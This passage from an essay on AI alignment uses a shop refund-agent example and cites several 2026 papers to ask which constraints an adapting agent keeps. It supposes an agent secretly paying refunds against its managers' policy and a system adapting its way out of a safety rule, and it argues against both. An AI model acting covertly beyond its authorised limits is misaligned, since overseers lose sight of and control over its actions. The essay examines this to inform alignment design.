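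Freezing an agent has the unexpected advantage of preventing it from learning to fit in at the dishonest shop. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses agents whose way of resolving conflicts between goals comes from experience and selection. In that model, a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach an agent bad conduct as effectively as a good one can teach it good conduct. The results concern an idealized learner, not a language model, but an agent that kept learning at the shop might well come to fit in.

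Still, an agent shouldn't necessarily keep everything it started with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a simulation of people with AI assistants in a steadily changing environment. The more strongly an assistant pulled its user towards the user's own past values, the worse off the population ended up. But the simulation rewards people for keeping up with their surroundings, so it doesn't show which changes they should resist. The agent should follow the switch from refunds to replacements but not the order to lie.

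So a judgement relative to the environment needs a fixed element, and that element has to be small. *Artificial Id* (2026) similarly proposes separating what should change with the world from constraints that adaptation may not trade away. In one of its experiments, a change to a sensor made a useful behaviour harmful, and the system recovered because it kept adapting. The same freedom could let a system adapt its way out of a safety rule, though the experiment does not demonstrate this.

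It is harder to say what belongs among the constraints. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) notes that everyday norms depend on the setting and on a person's role in it, while some moral traditions hold that there is a minimal baseline of fairness, trust, cooperation and avoiding harm. Groups interpret even that baseline differently. Van Lier and colleagues take a useful negative test from the ethics of technology. A risk isn't acceptable just because an organization, a market or a majority accepts it, since the people who bear it may not know about it, as the shop's customers don't, or may have no choice. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly allow, in their exceptions, that some content is wrong for a model to produce regardless of what anyone does with it.

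A short list of requirements might be enough for the refund agent: it doesn't lie to customers about their parcels, doesn't get round the payment limit, and obeys the law in force. The last requirement stays the same when the law changes, as Christiano's "what the person wants" does when the person's wants change, so it is less likely to go out of date than a list of particular laws.

An agent can be wrong in thinking that a line has been crossed, and this matters for what it may do next. An agent that read the replacement policy carelessly might decide that the shop was cheating people out of refunds. If it declines openly and hands over the claims, a mistake takes some staff time, and somebody will soon correct it. If it quietly kept paying refunds, the shop might not find out for months, and even if the agent was right about its managers, it would have shown everybody else that it acts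 behind people's backs. Under the conditional view, an open refusal can count as part of a good response to conditions nobody approved, but secret payments can't, because the approval depended on people being able to see what the agent does.

The managers can rewrite the returns policy at any time. The fixed element has to be harder to change, so at least part of it must be somewhere they can't edit alone, such as the developer's terms of use or the law.
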